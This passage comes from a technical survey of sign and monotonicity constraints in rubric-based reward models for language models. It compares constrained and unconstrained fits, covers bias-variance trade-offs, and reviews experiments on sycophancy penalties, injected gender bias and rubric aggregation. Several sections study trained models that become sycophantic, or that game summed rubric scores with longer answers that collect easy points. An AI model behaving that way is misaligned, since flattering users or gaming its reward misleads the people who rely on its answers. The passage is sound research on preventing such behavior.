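A monotonicity constraint can remove both errors and real information from a reward. Developers can measure the net effect by comparing how well constrained and unconstrained models predict new data. Most of these measurements come from models of loans, criminal records and search results. These models take a list of numbers with known meanings, as does the second step of a rubric-based reward.

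The cleanest way to test the effect of the constraint is to fit the same kind of model with and without it. Many published comparisons instead compare a constrained model of one kind with an unconstrained model of another, which mixes the effect of the constraint with the effect of the model's design.

### The same model fitted twice

Wang and Gupta ran this test with additive models on three datasets. The table gives their results on held-out data. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

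| Prediction | Inputs | Constrained inputs | Measure | Free | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the bar exam | 2 | 2 | Accuracy | 94.89% | 94.97% |
| Credit card default | 2 | 1 | Accuracy | 81.55% | 81.60% |
| Credit card default | 24 | 6 | Accuracy | 82.02% | 80.86% |
| "Exciting" school funding requests | 2 | 2 | AUC | 0.517 | 0.518 |
| "Exciting" school funding requests | 28 | 2 | AUC | 0.746 | 0.746 |

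Four of the five differences are negligible. The gain on the bar exam, for instance, is about four of the 5,447 test students. The funding models with two inputs barely beat guessing, so they could hardly have shown a loss of accuracy from the constraint.

The exception is the credit model with 24 inputs, which lost 1.16 percentage points of accuracy. About 78% of the card users did not default, so a model that always predicts "no default" is about 78% accurate. The loss is more than a quarter of the unconstrained model's improvement over that baseline.

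Wang and Gupta attribute the drop to the randomness of the sample, because accuracy on the training data hardly changed (82.44% without the constraint, 82.35% with it). This is a good argument against the possibility that the constraint stopped the model from learning a real pattern, because that should have lowered training accuracy too.

The evidence that the constrained model's drop in accuracy is due to chance is weaker. The test set has about 6,000 users, so the constrained model got about 70 more of them wrong. If both models were tested on the same users, the gap comes only from users on whom they disagreed, and chance rarely produces a gap larger than twice the square root of that number. For chance to plausibly explain a gap of 70, the models would have had to disagree on just over 1,200 users, about a fifth of the test set. That seems like a lot for two additive models with the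 same inputs and almost the same training accuracy. A poor training run is another possible cause. Wang and Gupta used a single random split and gave no error bars, so their experiment can't settle the question.

*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* tests boosted trees on the same credit card data and four other credit datasets. For each dataset and each of three software libraries, it tunes an unconstrained and a constrained model over the same settings and compares them on the same test records. The table shows the percentage of AUC lost to the constraint as a range over the three libraries, with negative values meaning a gain.

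| Dataset | Training records | Constrained inputs | AUC lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.0 to 0.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.1 to 0.2% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8 to 1.2% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.0 to 2.9% |
| German consumer credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | −0.5 to 1.1% |

On the Taiwanese data, the 95% interval excluded zero for all three libraries, so the constraint probably does reduce accuracy slightly there, at least for boosted trees. This makes chance a less convincing explanation of the drop Wang and Gupta found. But the intervals come from resampling the test records, so they don't cover the variation from re-splitting the data or retraining the models.

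On the Polish bankruptcy data, the constrained models lost only a little AUC, but they lost 14% to 16% of the area under the precision–recall curve, which focuses on how well a model picks out the 4.7% of companies that went bankrupt. Best-of-n also depends on the very top of a ranking, so a developer should check the constraint's effect there as well as on average.

The large loss of accuracy is most likely because some of the 41 constraints conflict with the real relationships. Overlap between inputs could also contribute. Many financial ratios measure nearly the same thing, and the effect of one can reverse when the others are held fixed, as happened with thoroughness and accuracy in the earlier regression example. A long rubric could have the same problem.

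Results for additive models are mixed too. *Distilling Interpretable Models into Human-Readable Code* (2021) compares curves fitted with and without monotonicity. Both kinds did about equally well on COMPAS, a set of criminal records used to predict reoffending. The unconstrained curves were more accurate on credit data from FICO and on two ranking datasets, MSLR-WEB30K and CWS. But the software inferred each curve's direction from the data, so it may well have constrained inputs that no expert would have called monotone.

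In a study of how people choose to travel, *ParamBoost* (2026) added constraints to an additive model one type at a time, and each type lowered accuracy slightly. Monotonicity seemed to lower it the most, unless the model also had constraints on curvature, which limit how the slope of a curve can change.

The constraint often reduces accuracy only slightly, because many different models fit the same data almost equally well and some of them may already obey it. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) collects such models so that a user can choose one with the desired shape. On a diabetes dataset, the collection included a model with a monotone curve for blood pressure, and its other curves differed only slightly from the original ones.

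### Benchmarks of monotone models

The early papers on lattices reported favorable results, but few of them isolate the effect of the constraint. Gupta and colleagues did so in an experiment on matching business listings, where removing the constraint lowered accuracy by half a point. Seungil You and colleagues compared two monotone designs in their test on human raters' scores. Cotter and colleagues compared monotone lattice models with unconstrained neural networks at predicting what users of a search service wanted. With 500,000 queries and two of ten inputs constrained, the best lattice model was 64.6% accurate and the unconstrained network 64.3%. Constraining two inputs evidently did little harm, but the designs differ too much to say whether it helped.

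More recent work mostly compares monotone networks on a shared set of tasks. The table below, from Sartor and colleagues, gives the accuracy or error on each task, followed by the reported spread. Besides COMPAS, the tasks are to predict comments on blog posts, loan defaults, cars' fuel economy (Auto MPG) and heart disease.

| Monotone model | COMPAS, accuracy (%) | Blog posts, root mean squared error | Loans, accuracy (%) | Auto MPG, mean squared error | Heart disease, accuracy (%) |
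|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 68.5 ± 0.1 | 0.176 ± 0.005 | 63.7 ± 0.1 | – | – |
| Certified network | 68.8 ± 0.2 | 0.159 ± 0.001 | 65.2 ± 0.1 | – | – |
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 69.3 ± 0.1 | 0.154 ± 0.001 | 65.2 ± 0.1 | 10.31 ± 1.86 | 89 ± 1 |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9 ± 0.3 | 0.161 ± 0.001 | 65.1 ± 0.2 | 13.34 ± 2.42 | 86 ± 2 |
| Min-max network | 67.8 ± 0.1 | 0.163 ± 0.001 | 64.9 ± 0.1 | 10.14 ± 1.54 | 75 ± 4 |
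| Runje and Shankaranarayana | 69.2 ± 0.2 | 0.154 ± 0.001 | 65.3 ± 0.1 | 8.37 ± 0.08 | 89 ± 0 |
| Scalable monotonic network | 69.3 ± 0.9 | 0.150 ± 0.001 | 65.0 ± 0.1 | 7.44 ± 1.20 | 88 ± 4 |
| Nolte and colleagues | 69.3 ± 0.1 | 0.160 ± 0.001 | 65.4 ± 0.1 | 7.58 ± 1.20 | 90 ± 2 |
| Sartor and colleagues | 69.5 ± 0.1 | 0.149 ± 0.001 | 65.4 ± 0.1 | 7.34 ± 0.46 | 94 ± 1 |

Most of these designs perform about equally well on COMPAS and loans, where even the old sigmoid network nearly matches the newest one. The differences are larger on Auto MPG, but that dataset covers only 392 cars and its results also have a larger spread.

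In 2026 Krasnov and colleagues reported accuracies of 69.6% on COMPAS and 65.49% on loans, each within 0.1 points of the best result above. Their error of 0.154 on blog posts and accuracy of 89.6% on heart disease were both worse than Sartor and colleagues' results, which Krasnov and colleagues left out of their comparison. In the same comparison, the 2016 Crystals lattice ensembles score 66.3% on COMPAS and 65.0% on loans.

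Rankings in such tables can change when another laboratory runs the same designs. In *Learning Monotonic Probabilities with a Generative Cost Model*, Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran several of them ten times each. On blog posts, Runje and Shankaranarayana's network had an error of 0.169, compared with 0.154 above, and the scalable network had 0.178, compared with 0.150. These differences between laboratories are larger than most of those between methods.

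None of these tables includes a free neural network, so they can't show how much the constraint reduces accuracy. The closest comparison is between two versions of Tang and colleagues' model. One guarantees monotonicity, while the other assumes only that the input and the outcome both tend to rise with some hidden factor, as body mass index and diabetes might. The looser version did clearly better on three of six datasets, and the two were about level on the rest. Its largest AUC gain was from 0.784 to 0.789. Tang and colleagues conclude that real relationships don't always fit the stricter assumption. But dropping the guarantee doesn't in itself improve accuracy, since a network that used an older penalty method, also without a guarantee, was the least accurate of all nine models on four of the six datasets.

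### The cost of a simpler model

A developer who replaces an unconstrained neural network with a sign-constrained weighted sum both simplifies the model and restricts the signs of its weights. To measure the two effects separately, the developer can also fit an unconstrained weighted sum. Any drop in accuracy from the network to the unconstrained sum is due to the simpler model, and any further drop to the constrained sum is due to the constraint.

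*RecourseBench* (2026) gives a rough idea of the first gap, using linear models and ordinary neural networks without constraints.

| Dataset | Accuracy, linear | Accuracy, network | AUC, linear | AUC, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.819 | 0.824 | 0.903 | 0.898 |
| Boston Housing | 0.843 | 0.863 | 0.929 | 0.937 |
| COMPAS | 0.669 | 0.694 | 0.741 | 0.742 |
| Credit | 0.710 | 0.714 | 0.766 | 0.777 |

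On COMPAS the linear model is 2.5 points less accurate, a gap larger than the range of results in the table of monotone models, but its AUC is almost the same. AUC depends only on how a model ranks people, while accuracy here also depends on the cutoff between yes and no. A reward model mainly has to rank responses, so the accuracy figures may overstate what a developer would lose by using a weighted sum.

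### When the constraint helps and when it hurts

Statisticians split a model's expected squared error into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the gap between the truth and the model's average prediction over many possible training sets. Variance is how much the predictions change from one training set to another. Noise is the randomness that no model can predict. A constraint reduces variance by excluding some of the functions that the model could otherwise learn from random errors in the data. If the true function is among those excluded, the constraint also adds bias.

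To illustrate the balance with a single weight, suppose the free estimate is normally distributed around the true weight and the constraint replaces every negative estimate with zero. The table gives the constrained estimate's average squared error divided by the free estimate's.

| True weight, in standard errors | Constrained error ÷ free error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
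| −0.5 | 0.66 |
| −1 | 1.24 |
| −2 | 4.04 |

The constraint always helps when the direction is right, though only slightly once the true weight is well above zero. It also helps when the direction is slightly wrong, as long as the true weight is above about −0.84 standard errors. In that range, replacing noisy negative estimates with zero removes more variance than it adds bias.

Quadrupling the data halves the standard error, so more data moves a weight away from the middle of the table. Suppose the true weight is −0.05. With 100 comparisons and a standard error of 0.1, it is half a standard error below zero, and the constraint reduces the error by about a third. With 1,600 comparisons, it is two standard errors below zero, and the constraint makes the error four times as large. With still more data, the free estimate approaches −0.05 while the constrained one stays at zero.

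If the true weight is 0.1 instead, the constraint lowers the error by 24% with 100 comparisons and by 4% with 400, and has little effect with more. The Lending Club result is consistent with this, since the constraint barely reduced accuracy on a dataset of over 800,000 records.

Least squares has a similar property with several weights. If the weighted sum is the right model and all the true weights have the required signs, the constrained fit's predictions for the training responses are never further from the true values overall than the free fit's. Requiring the wrong sign for even one weight removes this guarantee and can distort the other weights, because they are all fitted together.

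Krasnov and colleagues tested a case where every direction imposed by the constraint is correct. They generated data from random polynomials with positive coefficients and fitted the same type of network with and without the constraint. With four inputs, the median squared error was 105 for the unconstrained network and 0.01 for the constrained one. With six inputs, the errors were 16,063 and 0.05. Gaps this large suggest that the unconstrained network was unusually prone to overfitting, so the constraint is unlikely to help a weighted sum as much.

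The German credit data, with 700 training records, are a more realistic test of whether the constraint helps when data are scarce. With the constraint, CatBoost's AUC improved by 0.5%, but the AUCs of the other two libraries fell. With only 300 test records, all three intervals for the change in AUC include zero.

### Accuracy on biased judgments

These accuracy comparisons assume that the held-out data is correct. That is reasonable for loan defaults and bar exam results, which are recorded outcomes, but not for test labels that reflect the annotators' biases.

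Suppose that in a fifth of the test pairs the two responses differ only in candor, and annotators pick the less candid one in 70% of those pairs. An unconstrained reward that has learned to penalize candor matches their choice on 70% of these pairs. A constrained reward with a weight of zero on candor produces ties, so it matches on 50% if the developer breaks ties at random. Its overall accuracy is 4 points lower (a fifth of 20), even though it no longer penalizes candor, which the developer wants. A reward with a positive weight on candor would match on only 30%, and its overall accuracy would be 8 points lower than the unconstrained reward's.

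One remedy is to have more careful judges relabel a sample of the test pairs. Developers can also count how often each reward function ranks a dominated response above the one that dominates it. This requires criterion scores but no preference labels, so biased choices can't distort the count. It also detects errors in rare cases, such as the law students with very low test scores, which barely affect average accuracy.

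### What a reader can check

Readability is a separate benefit, and how much the constraint adds depends on the model. The table assumes a reward with ten criteria.

| Model | Checking that a better score never lowers the reward | Finding out how much a criterion matters |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Read ten signs | Read ten weights |
| Additive model | Look at ten curves | Read how far each curve rises between two scores |
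| Single lattice, two grid values per criterion | Have a computer compare 5,120 pairs of neighboring corners | Choose values for the other nine scores, then compare two rewards |
| Monotonic network | Confirm that the design guarantees it and the code follows the design | Choose values for the other nine scores, then compare two rewards |

The constraint adds most where the model is otherwise hardest to read, as in a large network. Nobody can inspect such a network for errors the way they can check a weighted sum for a wrong sign or a curve for a falling stretch. Cotter and colleagues make this argument for nonlinear models in general.

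Knowing the direction of an effect still leaves much of the model unexplained. In a monotonic network, accuracy might barely affect the reward, or affect it only when clarity is high, and a reader would have to try many combinations of scores to find out. With a weighted sum, a reader can recompute any reward by hand and see which criterion decided a comparison.

Designers can recover some readability in complex models by limiting what passes between the models' parts. In their model of luxury-goods sales, Cotter and colleagues reduced each customer review to a single number before averaging the reviews, so a developer could see if one review dominated a prediction. This version had a test error of 7,502 sales, slightly lower than the 7,737 of a version that kept several numbers per review. On the search queries, the same limit lowered accuracy by 0.3 points.

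No published user study appears to have tested whether people understand a model better when it is monotone. The closest evidence is from Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, who asked 57 people how much mental effort it took to read the curves of additive models. They collected ratings of 144 curves on a scale from 1 to 9. The best predictor was the number of kinks, meaning peaks and dips:

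effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of kinks).

This formula explained 86.4% of the variation in the curves' average ratings. A monotone curve has no kinks, so its predicted effort is 1.7. A curve with six kinks gets 4.4, and one with 50 gets 7.1.

The study supports the idea that monotone curves are easier to read, but it measured reported effort rather than understanding. The plots had no labels explaining the inputs, so readers could not notice when a curve contradicted common sense. Kruschel and colleagues also excluded 26 recruits who failed a test of reading graphs, so the curves may be harder for the general public to read.

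By the same formula, a curve with one peak has a predicted effort of 2.7, only one point more than a monotone curve. A developer who believes a criterion has an ideal point can therefore allow its curve one peak without making the reward much harder to read.

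## The constraint tested in rewards for language models

Developers can't tell from a reward's held-out accuracy how a language model trained on that reward will behave. Gaebler and colleagues ran the closest test of whether sign constraints change that behavior, training the same language models on rubric-based rewards fitted with and without the constraints.

### How the experiment worked

Claude Opus 4.7 drew 329 rubric items from Anthropic's constitution. The researchers used only 89 of them, because the others hardly varied among the responses. The prompts were political questions, harmful requests, requests for feedback on a piece of work, and requests to recommend one of two jobs.

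Each prompt had two to nine candidate responses that differed in relevant ways. A feedback prompt, for instance, had one candidate for each rating from 1 to 5. Gemma 3 12B scored the candidates on every item. Then, with the full constitution in its prompt, it ranked them by repeatedly picking the remaining candidate that best fitted the constitution. Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B each scored and ranked the candidates in the same way.

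The Plackett–Luce model describes the same sequence of picks. At each step, the chance that response i comes next is

e^(rᵢ) / Σₖ e^(rₖ),

where r is the reward and the sum covers the candidates still available. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the first response has a 67% chance of coming first, and the second then has a 73% chance of beating the third, so the model gives this ranking a probability of 49%. Each reward is a weighted sum of the 89 scores, and the fit finds the weights that make the observed rankings most probable.

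The 800 rankings from each model contain about 3,200 picks between two or more candidates. That isn't many for 89 weights, so a few weak items could easily get the wrong sign by chance, even if the rankings were unbiased.

The researchers took 1,000 new examples of each kind, selected the candidate response with the highest reward for each prompt, and fine-tuned the language model to imitate these responses. They then evaluated the responses that the fine-tuned model wrote, including some on topics excluded from training.

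### Penalizing sycophancy

In this experiment, a response is sycophantic if it shifts toward the user's stated opinion. Praise alone doesn't count, since a good poem may deserve it. The judge removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a new response, and compares it with the original. For example, if the model rates a poem 4 when the user says they love it, but 3 when it doesn't know the user's opinion, the first response counts as sycophantic. The judge scores a shift away from the user's opinion under a second item, performative independence.

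As noted earlier, only Gemma's free fit gave sycophancy a clearly positive weight, even though Gemma had the constitution in front of it when it ranked the responses. The researchers then subtracted a penalty from each of the three models' rewards:

new reward = fitted reward − β × σ × (sycophancy + performative independence),

where σ is the standard deviation of the fitted reward among the candidates and β sets the strength of the penalty. Penalizing both items keeps the model from learning to contradict the user instead.

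The outcome measure was the gap between a model's ratings of the same work when the user claimed to like it and when the user claimed to dislike it. Stronger penalties substantially reduced this gap in all three models. The training data contained only poems and mathematical solutions, but the gap also shrank for written arguments. At the stronger penalty settings, the gap was smaller than in the other open and closed models tested.

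The penalty also helped GPT-OSS, whose weight on sycophancy already had the right sign. The size of the weight evidently mattered too, and a sign constraint doesn't control size. For Gemma, the constraint would remove the incentive for sycophancy but might only bring the weight to zero, which would leave sycophancy unpenalized.

Some of the gap remained even at the strongest setting. Gaebler and colleagues attribute part of this to noisy scoring, because a large penalty selects the candidate with the lowest recorded sycophancy score, which is not always the least sycophantic one. They suggest averaging several scores for each response.

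### The refit with sign constraints

The researchers then refitted the reward with a sign constraint on every item except the two for liberal and conservative argument. Constraining those two would make little sense, since the political experiments raise one weight and lower the other by design.

They repeated their analyses with this reward and describe the results as "qualitatively similar". The sycophancy penalty still reduced the gap in ratings, and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, still varied little. Raising the weights on four helpfulness items still made the models more helpful and also more harmful. Every constrained weight had an acceptable sign throughout, so the constraint did not determine the balance between helpfulness and harm, which depended on the sizes of the weights.

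The constraint also had little effect on how the reward ranked responses to harmful requests. The researchers compared these rankings with those of five neural reward models, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. For the constrained reward, the correlations ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 when Gemma or Qwen supplied the scores and rankings, and from 0.37 to 0.50 when GPT-OSS did. The free reward agreed with the neural models about as well, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.45 for GPT-OSS. Higher agreement isn't necessarily better, since neural reward models can favor sycophancy themselves.

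So the constraint apparently did little harm, but these results are weak evidence about whether it helps. Most of the experiments add a large adjustment to the fitted weights, which can hide the difference between the free and constrained fits. Suppose each point of sycophancy adds 0.1σ to the free reward and nothing to the constrained one. With β = 1, each point then lowers the free reward by 0.9σ and the constrained reward by 1.0σ, so the two will nearly always select the same response.

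The constraint should matter most for Gemma with no added penalty, because only in that setting does the unconstrained reward alone favor sycophancy. Gaebler and colleagues report no statistical test of the difference the constraint makes there. They also trained only one model per setting, so a small difference could be due to variation between training runs.

The training was also off-policy, meaning the reward selected from responses written in advance. Two rewards that select the same response for every prompt produce identical training data, however differently they score the other responses. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the reward scores new responses from the model throughout training, so a small weight with the wrong sign has many more chances to affect what the model learns.

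### Injected gender bias

The hiring experiment tests whether a reward picks up a bias that the researchers put into the labels. Each prompt describes a person and asks which of two jobs suits them better. Women make up at least 90% of the workers in one job and at most 10% in the other. The same description appears once with a woman's name and once with a man's. Whenever the preferred recommendation went against the gender stereotype, the researchers reversed the preference with probability q, which they varied from 0 to 1.

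Neural reward models passed the bias on to the language models, while rubric-based rewards passed on little of it, with or without sign constraints. With the neural models, the bias also carried over to film recommendations, which were not in the training data.

The signs therefore can't explain the result. The rubric itself blocks the bias because it has no item that records which gender benefits. For example, if the model recommends nursing when it doesn't know the person's name, a different recommendation scores 3 on the rubric's scale.

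| Name | Recommended job | Fits the stereotype | Score for differential treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashley | Nurse | Yes | 0 |
| Ashley | Electrician | No | 3 |
| Michael | Nurse | No | 0 |
| Michael | Electrician | Yes | 3 |

The stereotypical recommendations and the others both average 1.5, so neither a positive nor a negative weight on this item can favor the stereotype overall. The protection therefore comes from what the rubric measures. This protection is incomplete, because another item could still correlate with stereotypical recommendations.

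The comparison also favors the rubric somewhat. The researchers fine-tuned the neural models on 400 hiring pairs and nothing else, but fitted the rubric reward to 200 of those pairs and about 600 unaltered rankings from the other three tasks. The unaltered rankings limited how far the biased pairs could move the rubric's weights. A neural model trained on the same mixture might have learned less of the bias.

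A better test of the signs, which the researchers didn't run, would corrupt the labels on a behavior that the rubric does give a direction. If they had altered the feedback rankings to favor sycophantic answers, an unconstrained fit would probably have learned a growing positive weight on sycophancy, while a constrained fit could not have raised that weight above zero.

### Adding up scores or asking for one rating

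Many rubric-based systems satisfy the sign constraint without fitting any weights. According to *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026), existing rubric judges typically give every criterion the same positive weight. For these systems, the main alternative to a monotone sum is a judge that reads the whole rubric and returns a single rating, rather than a sum with weights fitted without constraints, as in the compositional preference models. Gunjal and colleagues call the monotone sum explicit aggregation and the single rating implicit aggregation.

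Implicit aggregation does not guarantee that a response satisfying all the criteria gets a higher score. The judge's instructions call for this, but nothing enforces them.

Implicit aggregation nevertheless did better in experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, it scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on ratings from a judge with no rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the gain was up to 7%. The explicit sum also improved on the original model, but the researchers found fixed weights hard to tune and sometimes brittle.

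A positive weight moves the reward in the right direction only if its criterion describes something desirable. Gunjal and colleagues state that they word pitfalls positively, but a sample rubric in their appendix has a pitfall that begins "Does not mention the risks", with a weight of −1. If a developer replaced that weight with the fixed 0.9 that Gunjal and colleagues assign to pitfalls, the reward would rise when an answer left out the risks, even though every weight would be positive.

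Later comparisons suggest that a model trained on the explicit sum learns to collect easy points, which also makes its answers longer. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company NAVER, compares the two methods on harder versions of HealthBench, with and without an adjustment that penalizes length.

| Benchmark | Explicit | Implicit | Explicit, adjusted for length | Implicit, adjusted for length |
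|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 56.19 | 50.50 | 3.82 | 31.94 |
| HealthBench Professional | 68.30 | 64.07 | 44.57 | 53.45 |

The explicit sum produced answers about twice as long. It also got higher unadjusted scores, but HealthBench adds up points for criteria too, so the benchmark has the same weakness as the reward.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* traces the problem to adding up the criteria, by keeping their wording the same and changing only how they are combined. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on the weighted sum raised its HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1. But the model was also scored on separate criteria, written by physicians and not used in training, for whether the answer suits the user. That score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model's answers became four times as long, but length did not cause the drop, since cutting them by 42% did not change this second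 score. Having the judge score the same criteria as one list recovered nearly 40% of the loss. Grouping the criteria into units that count only when all their criteria are met recovered a third.

All-or-nothing units are compatible with monotonicity, because meeting one more criterion can complete a unit but never undo one. Scoring the criteria separately and multiplying the results within each unit would still guarantee monotonicity. Much of implicit aggregation's gain here may therefore come from not adding up criteria independently, and a monotone reward can do the same.

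*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives an informal argument that a single overall rating reveals little about any one criterion. With K equally weighted criteria, a difference on one of them makes up only 1/K of the overall difference, and the information about it in a single comparison shrinks roughly as 1/K², to about a hundredth for ten criteria.

Judges that score several criteria in one prompt are also sensitive to the order of the criteria, which should be irrelevant. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that order had a significant effect on scores in 58 of 60 cases. In the most extreme case, the average score on a criterion moved by 0.80 points. Changing the order between scorings and averaging the results reduces the effect.

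Explicit weights can mislead a reader too. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that equally weighted criteria can have unequal effects when the judge separates good from bad more sharply on some of them. If a judge scores one criterion 0.9 when it is met and 0.1 when it is not, but scores another 0.6 and 0.4, the first has four times the effect, though both effects have the right sign. In *From Structure to Validity* (2026), reweighting the criteria while keeping the judge's verdicts fixed did not consistently improve accuracy. This fits Dawes's finding that the sizes of the weights often matter less than their signs.

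### Whether judges respect dominance

Even without a guarantee, a judge might always prefer a dominating response in practice. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, tested this with 4,200 pairs of short answers to simple tasks, such as saying which of two numbers is larger. A program checked each answer on five yes-or-no criteria, including correctness and concision. One answer dominated the other in 2,566 pairs, the two were equal on every criterion in 289, and each was better on at least one criterion in the remaining 1,345.

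In the main test, six open-weight models received only the correct criterion results, not the answers. Their instructions were to choose the dominating answer if there was one and otherwise to declare a tie or a conflict, without inventing weights or counting votes. All six handled every case of dominance and equality correctly, but they wrongly picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the conflicts.

| Judge | Picked a winner in a conflict, given the criterion results | Chose the dominating answer, given the text and an ordinary prompt | Chose the dominating answer, given the text and the explicit rule |
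|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26% | 96.5% | 75.3% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 9% | 96.4% | 47.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 22% | 94.8% | 65.6% |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 18% | 96.1% | 51.3% |
| GLM-4-9B | 81% | 96.2% | 44.6% |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 10% | 98.6% | 73.5% |

Picking a winner in a conflict does not violate monotonicity. A weighted sum also picks one, and any reward must, because training needs a ranking. But a sum resolves every conflict with weights that a developer can read. Pan and colleagues tried to infer the judges' hidden rule by swapping the order of the two answers. In all 577 cases where a judge chose the same answer both times, that answer won on more criteria, as it would under equal weights. Many other choices depended on position. In 766 of the 1,345 conflicts, GLM-4-9B chose whichever answer came first in both orders.

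The results on the text itself matter more for a reward, since a judge normally has to read the responses. When simply asked to pick the better answer, the judges failed to choose the dominating one in about 1% to 5% of pairs, though some of these failures may be ties rather than reversals. The judges did much worse with the explicit rule, probably because they had to work out all five criteria and had more ways to decline to choose.

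Reasoning almost eliminated the errors in applying the rule. When three models could reason before answering, they broke it in 2 of 9,720 judgments on conflicts. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, reading the text, correctly judged all 400 presentations of dominance and equality. The lack of a guarantee may matter little when the judge is strong and the criteria are this easy to check.

Criteria such as helpfulness are harder, because judges and people can disagree about the scores. Pan and colleagues selected 23 pairs of real responses for which four human raters agreed that each response was better on at least one criterion, so neither dominated the other. GPT-6.1 Sol was told to apply the dominance rule but still picked a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments. Each time, it applied the rule correctly to its own scores, but those scores differed from the raters'. Any sum of its scores with positive weights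 would have picked the same winners, so changing the weights could not have made up for the mistaken scores.

How often human choices contradict the scores also depends on who does the scoring. In the MultiPref dataset, people compare two responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, then choose one overall. Pan and colleagues examined 2,707 choices in which one response dominated the other on the person's own scores, and one response, not necessarily the same one, dominated on the average scores of three other people. The overall choice contradicted the person's own scores in 0.6% of cases and the other people's average scores in 28.8%.

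The first figure supports the assumption behind the constraint, at least for criteria this broad, although people may also adjust their scores to match the response they already prefer. The second figure suggests why an unconstrained fit can still produce negative weights. Reward models usually combine choices made by one party with criterion scores given by another, so a response that looks dominated in the data may have seemed better to the person who chose it.

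## What goes wrong when the true preference is not monotone

Suppose people like answers best when they contain a moderate amount of detail. On a scale from 1 to 5, and with everything else about the answer held fixed, detail has these true values:

| Detail | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

A developer who believes more detail is always better will require the reward never to fall as detail rises. No such reward can match these values. The harm from this mismatch depends on the form of the reward and on which answers the annotators rated.

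### The best monotone fit

We first assume that annotators rate the same number of answers at each level and that their average ratings equal the true values. Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing curve with the smallest squared error. The standard algorithm, pooling adjacent violators, finds neighboring levels where the value falls, replaces their values with the average, and repeats until the value no longer falls anywhere.

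| Values at levels 1 to 5 | What happens next |
|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.9 is above 0.5, so pool levels 3 and 4 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.7 is above 0.1, so pool levels 3 to 5 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.6 is above 0.5, so pool levels 2 to 5 |
| 0.2, 0.525, 0.525, 0.525, 0.525 | Stop |

The best level and the worst level now get the same reward, so best-of-n picks arbitrarily between a level 3 answer and a level 5 answer that differ only in how detailed they are. A monotone Bradley–Terry model fit to comparisons instead of ratings is also flat from level 2 upward when there are equally many comparisons between every two levels.

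### Uneven data and a straight line

Annotators seldom see all levels equally often, because most language models rarely write extremely detailed answers before training. Suppose the ratings are distributed as in the table below. Pooling now weights each level by its number of ratings, so levels 3 to 5 share a value of 0.74 and level 2 keeps its value of 0.6. A weighted sum has only one slope for detail, which is about 0.16 in the best fit.

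| Detail | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ratings | 40% | 30% | 20% | 8% | 2% |
| True value | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Monotone curve | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Straight line | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

The fitted line gives its highest reward to the worst level. The sign constraint doesn't cause this, since the unconstrained slope is already positive. A developer who fitted the line without the constraint and inspected the weight would see the expected sign and stop checking.

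The monotone curve does much less damage. Suppose a language model starts with the same spread of detail as the ratings, and training includes a penalty of strength β for drifting from that starting point. In the ideal case, training multiplies the share of answers at each level of detail by e^(reward/β), then rescales the shares to add up to 1. The table gives the average true value of the resulting answers.

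| Penalty β | Trained on the line | Trained on the monotone curve |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.10 | 0.74 |

Light training on the linear reward helps because it moves answers from levels 1 and 2 toward level 3, but heavier training pushes them past the peak to level 5. The monotone curve is flat above level 3, so a model trained on it keeps its original mix of levels 3, 4 and 5, in which level 3 is the most common.

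That protection fails if anything else in the reward rises with detail. If a criterion for covering many points adds just 0.05 per level of detail, the total reward is highest at level 5, and strong enough training again moves the model there.

New ratings don't fix the linear fit either, because a sloping line is always highest at one end of the scale. Suppose the developer notices that the trained model writes only level-5 answers and adds 100 ratings of them to the original 100. The unconstrained slope becomes −0.07, so the reward is now highest at level 1, which is worth 0.2. The constrained slope becomes zero, so the reward no longer depends on detail. Adding the squared detail score, as in the ideal-point fit, would put the peak at 2.9 even with the original uneven ratings.

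### Errors that move to another criterion

With several criteria, a constrained fit can assign the fall to the wrong one. Suppose a judge also scores readability, and in the data it is 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1 at the five levels of detail. Annotators in fact react only to the detail. The following reward still matches every true value:

reward = c(detail) + 0.4 × readability,

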